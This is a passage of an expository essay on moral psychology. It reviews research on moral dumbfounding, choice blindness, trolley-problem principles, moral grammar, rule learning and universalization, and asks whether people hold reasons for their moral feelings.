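After a student answered and gave reasons, the interviewer argued against them. If she mentioned inbreeding, he could point to the contraception, and if she thought the siblings would suffer emotionally, he could say that the experience had brought them closer. She then rated how confused, irritated and confident she was, and how much she had relied on reasoning or gut feeling. The researchers also looked for signs of dumbfounding: abandoned arguments, puzzled faces, statements such as "It's just wrong", and admissions that she could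 not explain her answer.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, report the main figures from the original study of the incest story. At first, 20 per cent of the students said that what the siblings did was OK, and by the end 32 per cent did. Royzman and colleagues take this to imply that the other 68 per cent were dumbfounded, but that figure is an upper limit, since a student who kept her verdict might also have kept a reason for it. The original study's sample was small and came from one university, yet it was the only direct evidence of dumbfounding for almost twenty years.

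### Did the students believe that nobody would suffer?

Royzman and colleagues suspected that many people don't believe the story's happy ending. They asked 24 undergraduates to read about Julie and Mark and rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The students found it fairly easy to believe that the siblings would keep their secret (83 on average), but hard to believe that the relationship would not suffer (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings and those close to them (20). The researchers had not asked whether the siblings did wrong, so the students were not defending a verdict they had already given, although they may have had one in mind.

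Haidt could reply that the interviewer's arguments were meant to remove such doubts. Royzman and colleagues therefore interviewed another 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved of what the siblings did. These students could choose reasons from a list or add their own. The interviewer then told them that no harm had occurred or would occur. None changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons they gave fell from about two to 0.3. Fifteen of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong.

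So most of these students looked dumbfounded. But when the researchers asked whether they could now believe there would be no bad consequences, all 21 said no. The interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, and all 17 agreed they had been wrong to give up their reasons. Most said they had felt pressured, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible.

Some students had even given up reasons that the interviewer hadn't answered. Twelve of the 21 had objected that the sex could have harmed Julie and Mark emotionally. Saying that nobody was hurt doesn't answer this objection, just as it doesn't excuse a drunk driver who took a terrible risk and got home safely. Ten students had also said that incest was immoral in itself or against a norm, and seven of them later said they had no strong reason.

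This result casts serious doubt on interviews as a way of finding out whether people have reasons. But it doesn't show which reasons led to their verdicts, because people can pick a plausible reason from a list even if they didn't use it to reach their verdict.

In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who condemned the siblings Julie and Mark although their own beliefs gave them no reason to. They surveyed 53 students about the case. Four weeks later, they asked the students whether the act was harmless, and whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only when it harms someone. Fourteen students accepted both claims, and four of these had condemned the siblings.

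The researchers interviewed those four. One withdrew her condemnation, and another decided a harmless act could be wrong after all. A third said he had only been reporting what most people think. The fourth admitted his views were inconsistent but would not change them. Royzman and colleagues count him as one case of dumbfounding in 53, or just under 2 per cent.

The study can't show that dumbfounding is as rare as that figure suggests. Most of the 53 students had some reason available, so nobody knows whether they would have kept their verdicts without it. Only three students condemned the siblings even though their beliefs gave them no reason to. One of the three was dumbfounded, but three people are too few to establish a rate.

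The study also found that students who doubted the siblings' relationship would survive unharmed were much more likely to condemn them, and that disgust did not predict condemnation once the researchers accounted for this doubt. But a student might recoil from the incest first and then find the happy ending hard to believe. Royzman and colleagues accept this possibility, but reply that anyone who sincerely expects harm has a reason to condemn the act, wherever the expectation came from. That is true, but the expectation may only give the student a reason to keep a verdict they first reached in some other way.

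### Harm that people perceive implicitly

In *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2022) argue that perceptions of harm underlie even moral judgments that seem to concern purity. They understand harm broadly and think that cultures differ in what they regard as harmful. In one of their examples, from interviews by the anthropologist Richard Shweder, Brahmins in India condemned a son for eating chicken shortly after his father's death. Many Americans would see no victim, but the Brahmins believed the meal would stop the father's soul from reaching the afterlife. Given that belief, which Boudon would call a parameter of their context, their reason is easy to understand.

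People may also perceive harm without saying so. Royzman and colleagues cite an article by Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward (2014), which suggests that people quickly and automatically infer harm from acts they consider wrong, including supposedly harmless ones such as having sex with a corpse. If so, even after an interviewer had answered all of a student's objections about Julie and Mark, the student might still have the impression that someone would suffer.

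This impression of harm supports the thesis of implicit reasons only if it helps to produce the verdict. It can't have done so if people infer the harm because they already think the act is wrong. Haidt suggests something similar about abortion. People who oppose it tend to believe that life begins at conception, and he thinks a gut feeling against abortion may have led them to that belief. Perceived harm and the verdict may well influence each other. A faint sense of danger could make an act seem wrong, which could then make the danger seem greater.

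Haidt has some evidence that harm matters less than this suggests. With Silvia Koller and Maria Dias, he asked Americans and Brazilians about acts such as eating one's dead pet dog or cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most participants said nobody was hurt, but they usually condemned the acts anyway. Their answers about whether watching the act would bother them predicted their verdicts better than their answers about harm did.

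Gray's account can explain this, since people may perceive harm implicitly while denying it explicitly. But if someone has thought about the story, sincerely denies that anyone will suffer, and would not accept harm as a ground for her verdict, her impression of harm isn't a reason she holds, but something more like Ana's imagined bias against people poorer than herself.

The participants may also have had reasons that were not about harm to anyone in the story. When Royzman and colleagues gave the flag story to 26 University of Pennsylvania students, only 27 per cent called the act morally wrong, and those who did mentioned respect for the flag and the history it stands for. An interviewer who kept pointing out that nobody was hurt would not be addressing those reasons.

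Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, suggest that the interviewer may also have been asking about the wrong thing. Both anthropologists have lived in villages in Madagascar where people say that incest makes crops fail, canoes overturn and children die. When they asked why incest has these effects, the villagers gave many answers but were not satisfied with any. Astuti and Bloch think the villagers are less concerned with what one couple did than with what would become of a society that permitted incest. The villagers learn from kinship who they are and how to behave, and they find it hard to imagine living without its rules.

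Astuti and Bloch propose that the students in Virginia had a similar concern, which arguments about Julie and Mark's contraception could not remove. Such a concern is plausible among people in Madagascar, who have a word, *loza*, for the calamity that incest brings, but it is a conjecture about the students. Smith's objection to the followers of Hobbes would apply to any student who had never thought of incest as a threat to kinship.

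### Dumbfounding in China, India and the Middle East

Cillian McHugh has done much of the recent work in defence of dumbfounding. He and his colleagues repeated the original interviews, then developed a survey they could give to many more people. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that Royzman's criteria exclude too many people who may be dumbfounded. They estimate the rate of false exclusions at 50 per cent, compared with less than 10 per cent under criteria that McHugh and his coauthors published in 2020. Under the 2020 criteria, 17 to 19 per cent of participants still said that the incest was wrong but that they had no reason.

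For the 2023 article, the researchers surveyed people in or from non-Western countries. Participants judged a story and read three counterarguments in turn. They then said either that there was nothing wrong with the act, that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason, or that it was wrong and they could provide a valid reason. Only the second answer counted as dumbfounded. Participants who claimed to have a reason but wrote only "it's just wrong" did not count as dumbfounded, because Royzman might say that they were stating a rule.

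The Chinese participants were students in Luoyang. Of these, 42 judged four stories and another 123 judged only the cannibalism story. There were also 181 Indian participants and 253 people mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. For this last group, the researchers replaced the incest and cannibalism stories with two less offensive ones. In one, a man breaks a promise to his dying mother to visit her grave every week, and in the other, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. The table shows what percentage of each sample gave the dumbfounded answer.

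| Story | China (42) | China (123) | India (181) | Mainly Middle East and North Africa (253) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz steals the drug | 19 | – | 11 | 12 |
| Pushing someone in front of a trolley | 21 | – | 26 | 19 |
| Incest between siblings | 17 | – | 18 | – |
| Eating flesh from a corpse | 31 | 38 | 24 | – |
| Broken promise to a dying mother | – | – | – | 9 |
| Eating the family dog | – | – | – | 16 |
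| Dumbfounded at least once in four stories | 50 | – | 49 | 39 |

These percentages include people who saw nothing wrong with the act and so couldn't be dumbfounded. Of the 109 Indian participants who still condemned the incest, 33 (30 per cent) said they could not think of a reason. The figures for the last sample are also slightly low because they count people who skipped a story.

So people outside the West also admit to having no reason, although all the samples had links to universities and may not be typical of their countries. It is less clear whether they really had none. Someone who can't think of a reason may have one that she finds hard to put into words. She may also hesitate to call her reason "valid" after the survey's arguments against three common ones. The survey also didn't measure whether participants believed that the acts were harmless, which was Royzman's main concern.

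The results for Heinz are a reason for caution. The original researchers included his case because they expected people to be able to reason about it. Anyone who condemns him can say that he stole, so it is odd that between 11 and 19 per cent of participants couldn't think of a reason. Some of them probably had this reason but thought the survey had refuted it.

McHugh and colleagues answer that a person who keeps her verdict after losing her reasons is dumbfounded, because she now maintains it without support. That fits their definition, but it doesn't show that the verdict never rested on a reason. Royzman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross gave people evidence that risk-taking was linked to success as a firefighter, then completely discredited it. People continued to judge as if there were a link. They had formed the belief because of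 the evidence, and they kept it after the evidence was discredited. A student might likewise condemn Julie and Mark because of the danger of inbreeding, then remember that they used contraception and still feel that they did wrong.

### How a learned verdict could leave no reason to retrieve

Some dumbfounded people may have had no reasons. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, propose that people learn to recognise wrong acts much as they learn to recognise members of any other category. A frequent traveller can quickly tell what belongs in a suitcase because she has packed one many times. Someone who has often treated an act as wrong can likewise classify it as wrong automatically, without knowing a rule. Even changing the subject in disgust, without saying that the act is wrong, is enough to reinforce the habit.

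According to McHugh and colleagues, this explains why taboos are especially likely to leave people dumbfounded. A child learns that incest is wrong from people who look disgusted and don't want to discuss it, so she may go years without hearing an argument. In 2016 a committee of the Scottish Parliament rejected a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults in less than a minute, without debate. But people constantly complain about broken promises and offer excuses for them, so by the time Ben fails to appear, Ana has had plenty of practice at explaining what is wrong with letting someone down.

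A person who learned her verdict this way may search her memory thoroughly and find no reason, because she never had one. This is a problem for Boudon's theory, which requires metaconscious reasons to be retrievable.

But people may have reasons they can't report. McHugh and colleagues compare dumbfounding with experiments in which people struggled to explain why an imaginary creature was or wasn't a cat. Those people may have been responding to features of the animal that they couldn't list. If moral categories work the same way, people's verdicts may rest on a principle they can't state. Practice can also make a consciously learned rule automatic. A woman may refuse to lend money to her cousin long after she has forgotten the incident that made her decide not to. She had a reason for her distrust at first, even if she can no longer recall it.

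Boudon might say the child has a reason to trust the adults around her, since they seem better informed. That trust gives her a reason to think incest is wrong, but she could have that reason without any idea of what is wrong with it. And a child who just copies a look of disgust may not have judged that her parents know best.

The 2023 results fit this theory only partly. In India, people were less often dumbfounded about Heinz than about the other stories, as one would expect if people discuss theft openly. But people in both India and the mainly Middle Eastern and North African sample were dumbfounded most often about pushing someone in front of a trolley, which isn't a taboo that people refuse to talk about. This result is compatible with the theory, which allows dumbfounding over any category that has become habitual, but the theory didn't clearly predict it.

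### Defending the opposite of one's own answer

*Lifting the Veil of Morality*, by Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012), found that people can produce reasons too easily, whereas in dumbfounding they have too few. The researchers gave 160 people in Sweden a survey on a clipboard that asked how far they agreed with 12 moral statements. Some participants judged general principles, and others judged current issues such as government surveillance of e-mail.

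The researchers secretly reversed the meaning of two survey statements after participants had responded to them. They had lightly glued a slip with some of the statements over another version, and when a participant turned the page, the slip stuck to a patch of glue on the back of the clipboard. This exposed the reversed statements but left the participant's marks where they were. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted.

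The researchers then asked participants to read some statements aloud, including the two reversed ones, and explain their answers. Sixty-nine per cent accepted at least one of the reversals as their own view. Fifty-three per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had marked on at least one statement. Psychologists use the term choice blindness for people's failure to notice that the choice in front of them is not the one they made, even as they explain it.

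A participant who had just opposed surveillance might now explain that it helps the police catch terrorists, which can't be why she opposed it. This is better evidence of after-the-fact justification than a dumbfounding interview can provide, because the researchers knew her original answer. Her explanation might sound sincere, and a listener who hadn't seen the trick could easily take it for her real reason. So a fluent and relevant explanation is weak evidence of what produced a verdict, even when nobody has tampered with the survey.

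But the experiment shows very little about why she originally opposed surveillance. She may have been thinking of her privacy, or she may have had no definite view and marked the page almost at random. The researchers could have tested this by changing a fact before she answered, such as by telling her that a judge must approve each search. If that changed her answer, they would have evidence of an operative reason, meaning one that helped produce her answer, whatever she said about it later.

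Her defence of surveillance needn't be pure invention, either. Most people can see that surveillance might catch terrorists and that it invades privacy. She may have weighed both and opposed it, then mentioned the consideration she had originally thought less important when she saw that she had apparently supported it. She would still accept that consideration, but it wouldn't be the reason for her original verdict. The trick would probably work less often on people with a firm view, such as Ana about Ben.

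### Which claims about reasons survive?

The claim that a moral feeling rests on reasons may mean only that the person who has it, or somebody else, could find a reason for it afterwards. Dumbfounding shows that people sometimes can't find a reason for their own feelings, at least during an interview or survey. Somebody else usually can; a philosopher, for example, could give several objections to incest. But even where the claim is true, choice blindness makes it less interesting, because people can also find reasons for verdicts they never reached.

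Boudon claims that something the person holds as a reason caused the feeling. The evidence counts against this being true of *every* moral feeling. The student accepted that the siblings had harmed nobody, and that harmless acts are acceptable, but still condemned the siblings. That is hard to explain in Boudon's way, and so is the reaction of anyone who has learned to shudder at incest without learning what might be wrong with it. Such people probably exist, but nobody has reliably measured how common they are. Royzman's estimate of under 2 per cent excludes everyone who accepts a suitable reason, even if that reason played no part in their verdict, and McHugh's higher figures include people who had reasons but were persuaded to drop them during the survey.

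Boudon's claim still holds for many other feelings. It holds for Ana's anger if the anger disappears when she accepts the crash as an excuse. An interviewer might still confuse her into silence by dismissing the promise, the missed appointment and the missing phone call one by one, but her silence would be much weaker evidence about whether she had reasons than the change in her anger. Boudon must, however, stop treating people's explanations as confirmation of his theory unless changing the facts they mention also changes their feelings.

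People's inability to explain a moral feeling does not undermine the claim that an unconscious rule produced it. Someone who follows such a rule but cannot state it would probably look dumbfounded when asked to explain herself, much like the people who could not say what makes a creature a cat.

Dumbfounding also can't show that a feeling fails to respond to a good reason. Julie and Mark took a serious risk with their relationship. If that risk makes what they did wrong, a student who sensed it but couldn't describe it was responding to a good reason. If it doesn't, a student who spoke fluently about family life had no better reason to condemn them than one who said "It's just wrong."

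## Do people follow moral principles they cannot state?

To find moral rules that people follow but can't put into words, researchers have to look at how people judge particular cases, often stories about runaway trolleys. Asking people for their reasons won't uncover these rules.

### The trolley cases

The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the original trolley case in 1967. The driver of a runaway tram can stay on his track and kill five workmen, or steer onto another and kill one. Foot thought most people would tell him to steer towards the one. Judith Jarvis Thomson later replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch, and compared this with a case in which a bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man off a footbridge. Most people approve of throwing the switch and condemn the push, although either act kills one person and saves five.

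People who hear these stories know equally little about the five and the one in both cases, so their ignorance can't explain why they judge the cases differently. *Accounting for Context* (2026) notes that people often object to knowing nothing about those involved. Some details might matter to them, such as whether the one is a child.

Foot discussed an old explanation, the doctrine of double effect, which says that it can be permissible to cause a harm one foresees as a side effect, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to one's goal. The bystander at the switch doesn't need the trolley to hit the man on the side track, since diverting it would still work if he jumped clear. But the bystander on the footbridge needs the trolley to hit the large man, because otherwise it won't stop.

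Few people who give these verdicts have heard of double effect. If it produces their verdicts anyway, it is a tacit principle, a rule people follow but cannot state. But pushing a man also involves touching him, which throwing a switch doesn't, so we can't tell from these two cases which difference matters.

### Separating action, intention and contact

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, dealt with this problem by writing pairs of stories that differ in one feature. In four of their stories, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people:

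- Frank pushes a man off a footbridge so that the boxcar will hit him and slow down.
- Evan pulls a lever that drops the man off the footbridge, for the same purpose.
- Jeff could pull a lever to stop the man from falling, but lets him fall, again for the same purpose.
- Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track. The lever also drops a man onto the side track, where the boxcar will hit him.

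Frank touches the man and Evan doesn't, so comparing them isolates the effect of physical contact. Evan acts, whereas Jeff only fails to act. Evan also needs the boxcar to hit the man, whereas for Dennis the collision is a side effect.

The researchers analysed answers from 332 online participants, who rated each character's action on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). There were 18 pairs of stories, six for each feature. On average, participants judged harmful acts worse than harmful omissions, harm as a means worse than harm as a side effect, and harm by contact worse than harm without it. The difference was statistically significant in 17 of the 18 pairs, though most differences were small. On average, participants rated Evan's action half a point lower than Dennis's, and Frank's about one point lower than Evan's.

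The researchers then showed participants some of the pairs again, reminded them which story they had judged more permissible, and asked them why. They counted an explanation as adequate if it mentioned a real difference between the stories that could account for the person's verdicts. The table's rows overlap, and they give percentages of explanations, not of people, because each person could explain up to five pairs.

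| What the explanation contained | Action | Intention | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adequate reason | 81 | 32 | 60 |
| A reason that didn't fit the person's own verdicts | 6 | 16 | 10 |
| An admission of uncertainty | 5 | 22 | 4 |
| A denial that the two stories differed morally | 2 | 17 | 13 |
| An appeal to a mistake or to facts not in the story | 10 | 29 | 32 |

People's judgments about action and omission fit Boudon's account fairly well. Most participants could say that Evan had done something and Jeff hadn't, and very few denied that this mattered. They may have worked this out only when asked, but they accepted it as a reason.

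Participants could often see, by contrast, that contact had influenced their judgments, but some refused to defend it. One wrote that pulling had seemed more passive than pushing, but that this was now hard to justify. For that participant, contact was an influence like Ana's imagined bias against poorer people, not an implicit reason in Boudon's sense.

The intention principle is the hardest for Boudon to explain, because he holds that people can retrieve their metaconscious reasons, and these participants mostly couldn't. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007), a larger internet study of double effect, also found that people's justifications mostly failed to account for their judgments. But people may recognise a reason they can't produce unprompted. Someone who can't explain why Evan did worse than Dennis might agree immediately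 if an interviewer said, "Evan used the man to stop the boxcar." If she agreed, and then applied the same consideration to a new story, the principle would look much more like one of her reasons.

Cushman and colleagues also think the dumbfounding experiments hold people to too high a standard. A person who can't explain why incest is wrong may still know that her verdict follows the rule "siblings shouldn't have sex". Asking her to justify that rule is like asking why harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions. Many of the people who gave adequate explanations might not have been able to answer that either.

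### Mikhail's moral grammar

English speakers know that "he" can refer to Ben in "Ben thinks he is late" but not in "He thinks Ben is late". Few could state the rule, and nobody taught it to them. John Rawls suggested that our sense of justice might resemble our knowledge of grammar, and the legal scholar John Mikhail developed the comparison into a detailed theory in *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011).

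Mikhail's argument starts from the fact that people can judge stories they have never heard before, so they can't simply have memorised the right answers. Nor can they read the answers off the words. A trolley story might mention only that a man is standing on a side track, and leave the listener to realise that the trolley will kill him. Mikhail therefore thinks that the mind converts the story into a structured description before it applies any moral rule. In simplified form, the conversion goes like this:

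1. The listener picks out the acts and events and puts them in order. The bystander throws the switch, the trolley turns, and it reaches the man.
2. She works out what causes what. The trolley will hit the man and the collision will kill him.
3. She classifies the effects as good or bad. The man's death is bad, and preventing the deaths of the five is good.
4. She infers what the bystander intends. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, she assumes that people aim at good effects and try to avoid bad ones, so the bystander's goal must be to save the five. Whatever the bystander brings about in order to reach that goal is a means, and any other foreseen effect is a side effect.
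5. She recognises certain acts as being of a morally important kind, such as battery, which is roughly harmful contact without consent.

The moral rules apply only to the finished description. One forbids intentional battery. Another, a version of the principle of double effect, permits an act that causes harm as a side effect if the good outweighs the harm and there is no better alternative.

The word "by" gives a simple way to check the fourth step. The bystander at the switch saves the five by turning the trolley, not by hitting the man, so the collision is a side effect and the rules permit what she does. On the footbridge, she saves the five by making the trolley hit the man, so the collision is an intentional battery and the rules forbid it.

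We can apply these steps to a new story before anyone has judged it, so the theory's predictions can turn out to be wrong. Foot described a hospital that could save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but making the gas would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, whom the staff can't move. The sixth patient's death would be a side effect, so the rules as stated here would permit making the gas. Foot thought it would be wrong. If most people agree with her, Mikhail needs another rule or a different description of the case.

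Mikhail also thinks that part of moral grammar is innate, because parents don't teach children to distinguish means from side effects. Cushman and Greene (2011) report that some characteristic patterns of moral judgment appear by early childhood, but children could have learned them in the several years before then.

### Greene on emotion and personal force

*Our multi-system moral psychology* (Cushman, Young and Greene, 2010) describes two challenges to the idea that moral judgment is conscious reasoning. The first is that people judge by intuition, as Haidt holds, and the second is that emotion drives their judgments. Mikhail's theory supports only the first, since a mind could apply his rules without feeling anything. The psychologist Joshua Greene puts much more weight on emotion than Mikhail does.

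In Greene's dual-process theory, the thought of pushing a man to his death triggers an automatic emotional response. When people think more slowly and deliberately, they compare the number of lives at stake, which favours saving the five. According to the theory, most people condemn the push because their emotional response to it is strong, and approve of throwing the switch because it provokes little emotion.

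Greene's early evidence came from brain scans. In 2001 he and his colleagues reported that cases like the footbridge produced more activity in regions associated with emotion than cases like the switch. A 2004 study found more activity in regions associated with cognitive control when people approved of killing one person to save more in difficult cases. Such correlations can't show what caused the verdicts. Greene's group later gave people a distracting task while they judged the cases. The task slowed their approvals of such killings but not their condemnations, as the theory predicts, though it didn't change how many people approved.

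Greene and his colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, tested whether the alarm is set off by what they call personal force, which is present when the force that affects the victim comes directly from the agent's muscles. About a third of participants approved of pushing the man off the footbridge by hand, and roughly the same proportion approved of pushing him with a pole, but about 60 per cent approved of dropping him through a trapdoor by throwing a switch.

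The contact principle fitted people's verdicts on Frank and Evan well, but comparing those cases can't show whether contact or force matters, because Frank uses both his hands and his muscles on the victim and Evan uses neither. The principle also predicts that pushing someone with a pole should seem about as acceptable as using the trapdoor. People did not judge the two that way, which counts against the principle.

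Personal force alone didn't make most participants disapprove. In another version, the rescuer knocks a man off the footbridge while running to reach a switch. About four in five participants approved of this, presumably because the man's death was only a side effect. About as many approved when a bystander diverts the trolley onto a loop that leads back to the five, and it stops only because it hits a man on the loop. The bystander uses no personal force, but hitting the man is the means of saving the five, so Mikhail's rules would seem to forbid it.

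So personal force mattered mainly when the rescuer used the victim as a means. But an emotional response can depend on this only if an earlier process has worked out what the rescuer is trying to do and how. Mikhail's model describes much of that process, so his theory and Greene's are less opposed than they look. Guglielmo (2015), in *Moral judgment as information processing*, distinguishes the information that guides a moral judgment from the process that turns that information into a judgment. Evidence that people care about intention doesn't show whether they respond to it by feeling or by inference.

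### When a rule fits but doesn't produce the verdict

Moral judgments can fit a principle that people never consult, just as a stone's fall fits the law of gravity. Cushman and colleagues don't assume that people consult moral principles. They use "principle" to mean only a single factor that consistently changes people's verdicts when an experimenter varies it. Their experiments are good evidence that intention affects these verdicts, but they don't show that people have a rule about intention in their heads.

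Cushman and Young (2011) proposed another way people could reach the same verdicts. They showed that the distinctions between action and omission and between means and side effect also affect nonmoral judgments, and they found evidence that these nonmoral judgments explain why the distinctions affect moral ones. For example, people may condemn Evan more than Jeff because they see Evan as more of a cause of the man's death. They would then need only a general rule against causing harm, not a special rule that harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions.

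This would support Boudon's view. Nearly everyone can say that it is wrong to harm people deliberately, and would accept this as a reason. Participants who couldn't explain their verdicts about Evan and Dennis may have known this moral premise but been unable to report how they had come to see one harm as more deliberate than the other.

People's impressions of cause and intention may also depend partly on moral judgments they have already made, as some theories discussed by Guglielmo hold. The philosopher Joshua Knobe gave the best-known example in 2003. In his story, a company chairman approves a programme purely for profit, saying that he doesn't care about its effect on the environment. When the programme harmed the environment in the story, 82 per cent of people said he had harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, only 23 per cent said he had helped it intentionally. If people first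 decide that someone behaved badly and therefore see the harm as intended, their verdicts will fit the rule "intended harm is worse" even though the rule didn't produce them.

This is less of a problem for the boxcar stories, because the experimenters specified that Evan wanted the boxcar to hit the man and that Dennis didn't. It would matter more in ordinary life. Ana can't see Ben's intentions, so her existing anger at him might lead her to decide that he let her down deliberately.

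### How a child could learn a rule nobody states

In *Rational Rules* (2021), the philosopher Shaun Nichols proposes that children infer the finer points of moral rules from examples, through statistically sound reasoning, as an alternative to the view that these details are innate. One of the inferences depends on the size principle: if several rules could explain the examples, the examples favour the rule that covers the fewest cases.

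Suppose a child at a nursery is trying to work out the teacher's rule about toys and a shelf. A narrow rule would forbid 10 kinds of act, all of which involve putting toys on the shelf. A broad rule would forbid those 10 and another 20, such as leaving a toy on the shelf after someone else has put it there. The child sees the teacher scold three children, each for putting a toy on the shelf.

If the violations are a random sample of what the real rule forbids, then under the narrow rule each one had a 1 in 10 chance of being the one the child saw, and the probability of all three is (1/10)³, or 1 in 1,000. Under the broad rule, the probability is (1/30)³, or 1 in 27,000. The three examples therefore favour the narrow rule by 27 to 1. Both rules are consistent with everything the child saw, but under the broad rule it would be a strange coincidence that nobody got into trouble for leaving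 a toy on the shelf.

The child should also consider how plausible each rule seemed before the examples. If she had thought the broad rule nine times as likely as the narrow one, the examples would shift her odds to 27 to 9, or 3 to 1, in favour of the narrow rule. A single scolding for leaving a toy on the shelf would eliminate the narrow rule.

The result also depends on how the examples reach the child. If the teacher enforces the broad rule but only notices children putting toys on the shelf, the child will see the same scoldings under either rule. Each example then has a 1 in 10 chance under both, so the three together favour neither. A child who still concluded that leaving toys there was allowed would be mistaken.

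Nichols and his colleagues tested this kind of inference in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016) by giving adults examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule. When all the examples were acts, participants tended to assume that the rule didn't forbid allowing the same result to continue. They inferred a broader rule when the examples included people who had allowed the result. The researchers also studied transcripts of adults talking to young children and found that nearly all the relevant corrections concerned things children did, not things they let happen. A child who heard these corrections would have good evidence for a rule that covers harmful acts but not omissions, even if no adult mentioned the distinction.

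It is harder to see where children would get the evidence for double effect. Parents often say "don't hit", but they rarely have occasion to comment on whether a child harmed someone as a means of helping others or as a side effect of helping them.

Even where Nichols is right, the child's inference is rational only in a limited sense. The scoldings give her a reason to believe that the rule exists, but not that it is a good rule, and she would learn an unjust rule just as well from the same number of examples. Boudon's transsubjective reasons, by contrast, have to count in favour of the rule itself.

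### What if everyone felt free to do that?

One person who doesn't vote almost certainly won't change the result of an election, but many people think not voting is wrong. When asked why, they tend to say, "What if everybody did that?" *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) calls this reasoning universalization and tests whether people actually use it to make moral judgments or only cite it afterwards.

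When people judge an action by asking what would happen if everyone did it, they can't mean the question literally, because society would collapse if everyone became a dentist and nobody thinks dentistry is wrong. The researchers suggest that people instead ask what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do it. Dentistry passes this test because most people already feel free to become dentists and don't want to.

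In the scenario used in the main experiments, twenty people on holiday are fishing in a lake. A new hook would let them catch many more fish. The lake can sustain fewer than three people using the hook, but the fish will die out if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook, and he knows nobody else will. In one version, the others aren't interested in catching more fish. In the other, they would like to use the hook but have decided against it because they are worried about the fish.

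John's hook does no damage in either version of the story, and the community has no rule against it. Yet 76 per cent of participants found it acceptable for John to use the hook when nobody else was interested in using one, and only 44 per cent did when everyone was. The theory predicts this difference, because if everyone felt free to use the hook, the fish would die out only in the version where everyone is interested.

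Participants might instead have thought that the others' restraint showed the hook to be against local custom. To test this, the researchers kept the restraint the same and varied only whether too many hooks would destroy the fish. In both versions, all the others were now interested in using the hook but refrained out of loyalty to traditional fishing methods, without knowing of any danger to the fish. John's action was acceptable to 51 per cent of participants when the fish were at risk and to 93 per cent when any number of hooks was harmless.

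Levine and her colleagues also gave the theory a mathematical form. Let U(0) be how well things go for everyone if nobody uses the hook, and U(nᵢ) how well they go if all nᵢ interested people use it. The probability that a person finds John's action acceptable is then

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(nᵢ)) + β))

τ measures how strongly the consequences affect the verdict, and β measures any general tendency to approve or disapprove. In an invented example, τ = 0.1, β = 0 and U(0) = 0. If a few extra hooks would make things better by 10, the exponent is −1 and the probability of approval is about 73 per cent. If twenty hooks would make things worse by 20, the exponent is 2 and the probability falls to about 12 per cent.

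The theory makes different predictions from its rivals. Suppose eight people are interested in the hook. People who universalize should disapprove of John using it if the fish will die out once seven people use it, but approve if the fish will die out only once thirteen do. Someone who considers only the actual effects of John's hook should give the same answer in both cases. Someone who pessimistically expects all the interested people to use it should object most when John's use might be what destroys the fish, and not when nineteen others would have destroyed them anyway.

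The researchers publicly registered their plans before running this experiment, in which they asked each person about six different numbers of interested people. Approval fell most sharply around the point where the fish would die out, and when the researchers moved that point, the fall in approval moved with it. This largely answers Opp's complaint that theorists pick people's reasons after the fact, at least for this kind of case.

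But the researchers fitted their formula only to the 27 per cent of participants whose answers varied. Another 55 per cent approved of John's action whatever the number of interested people, and 18 per cent always disapproved. The researchers had also excluded half of the original 700 participants for failing questions checking that they understood and accepted the story. Excluding them avoids the problem with the Julie and Mark story, which people disbelieved, but makes it harder to say how common universalizing is in the general population.

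The researchers also found signs of universalizing in children aged 4 to 11. In one story, Jimmy wants to take a rock from a path for his collection. Children were more likely to approve if nobody else wanted a rock than if all the other children wanted one but had decided to leave the path alone. Again, most children weren't affected. Nearly 80 per cent of those who heard both kinds of story gave the same answer to both.

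Universalization is probably the best example so far of an implicit reason in Boudon's sense. When researchers gave a separate group several explanations of why John's action was wrong, 86 per cent found "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" convincing. People may not have been thinking of this explanation when they reached a verdict, but they recognise it, and the pattern of other people's verdicts suggests that it isn't just an excuse. The concern isn't selfish either. When John ran tour boats and wanted to use a motor oil that could destroy the fish, people still objected more if the fishermen were also interested in using the oil, although John's business didn't depend on the fish.

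Kant made a similar test the basis of morality, and it has long faced the same difficulty. If John uses the hook on July 17, it is unclear whether people should imagine everyone feeling free to use it, only everyone named John, or everyone on July 17. If only one person at the lake is named John, the lake could survive everyone of that name using the hook. Levine and colleagues leave this question open. People evidently ignore names and dates, so they must already have some idea of which facts are relevant, and the test doesn't explain where they get it.

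### When may someone jump the queue?

No rule forbids the act in the fishing experiments, whereas everyone knows the rule against jumping a queue, though people often make exceptions to it. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, asked 301 people about 25 reasons for jumping a queue at a deli, an airport or a bathroom. For example, a customer might want a new soup spoon after dropping his, or a traveller's flight might leave in 20 minutes.

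Participants also estimated how jumping the queue would affect the queue-jumper and the people waiting, and what would happen if everyone in that situation did it. Their answers to this last question had the strongest connection with their verdicts. Their estimates of how much the queue-jumper would gain had no clear effect. Participants gave much the same verdicts whether they answered these questions before or after judging.

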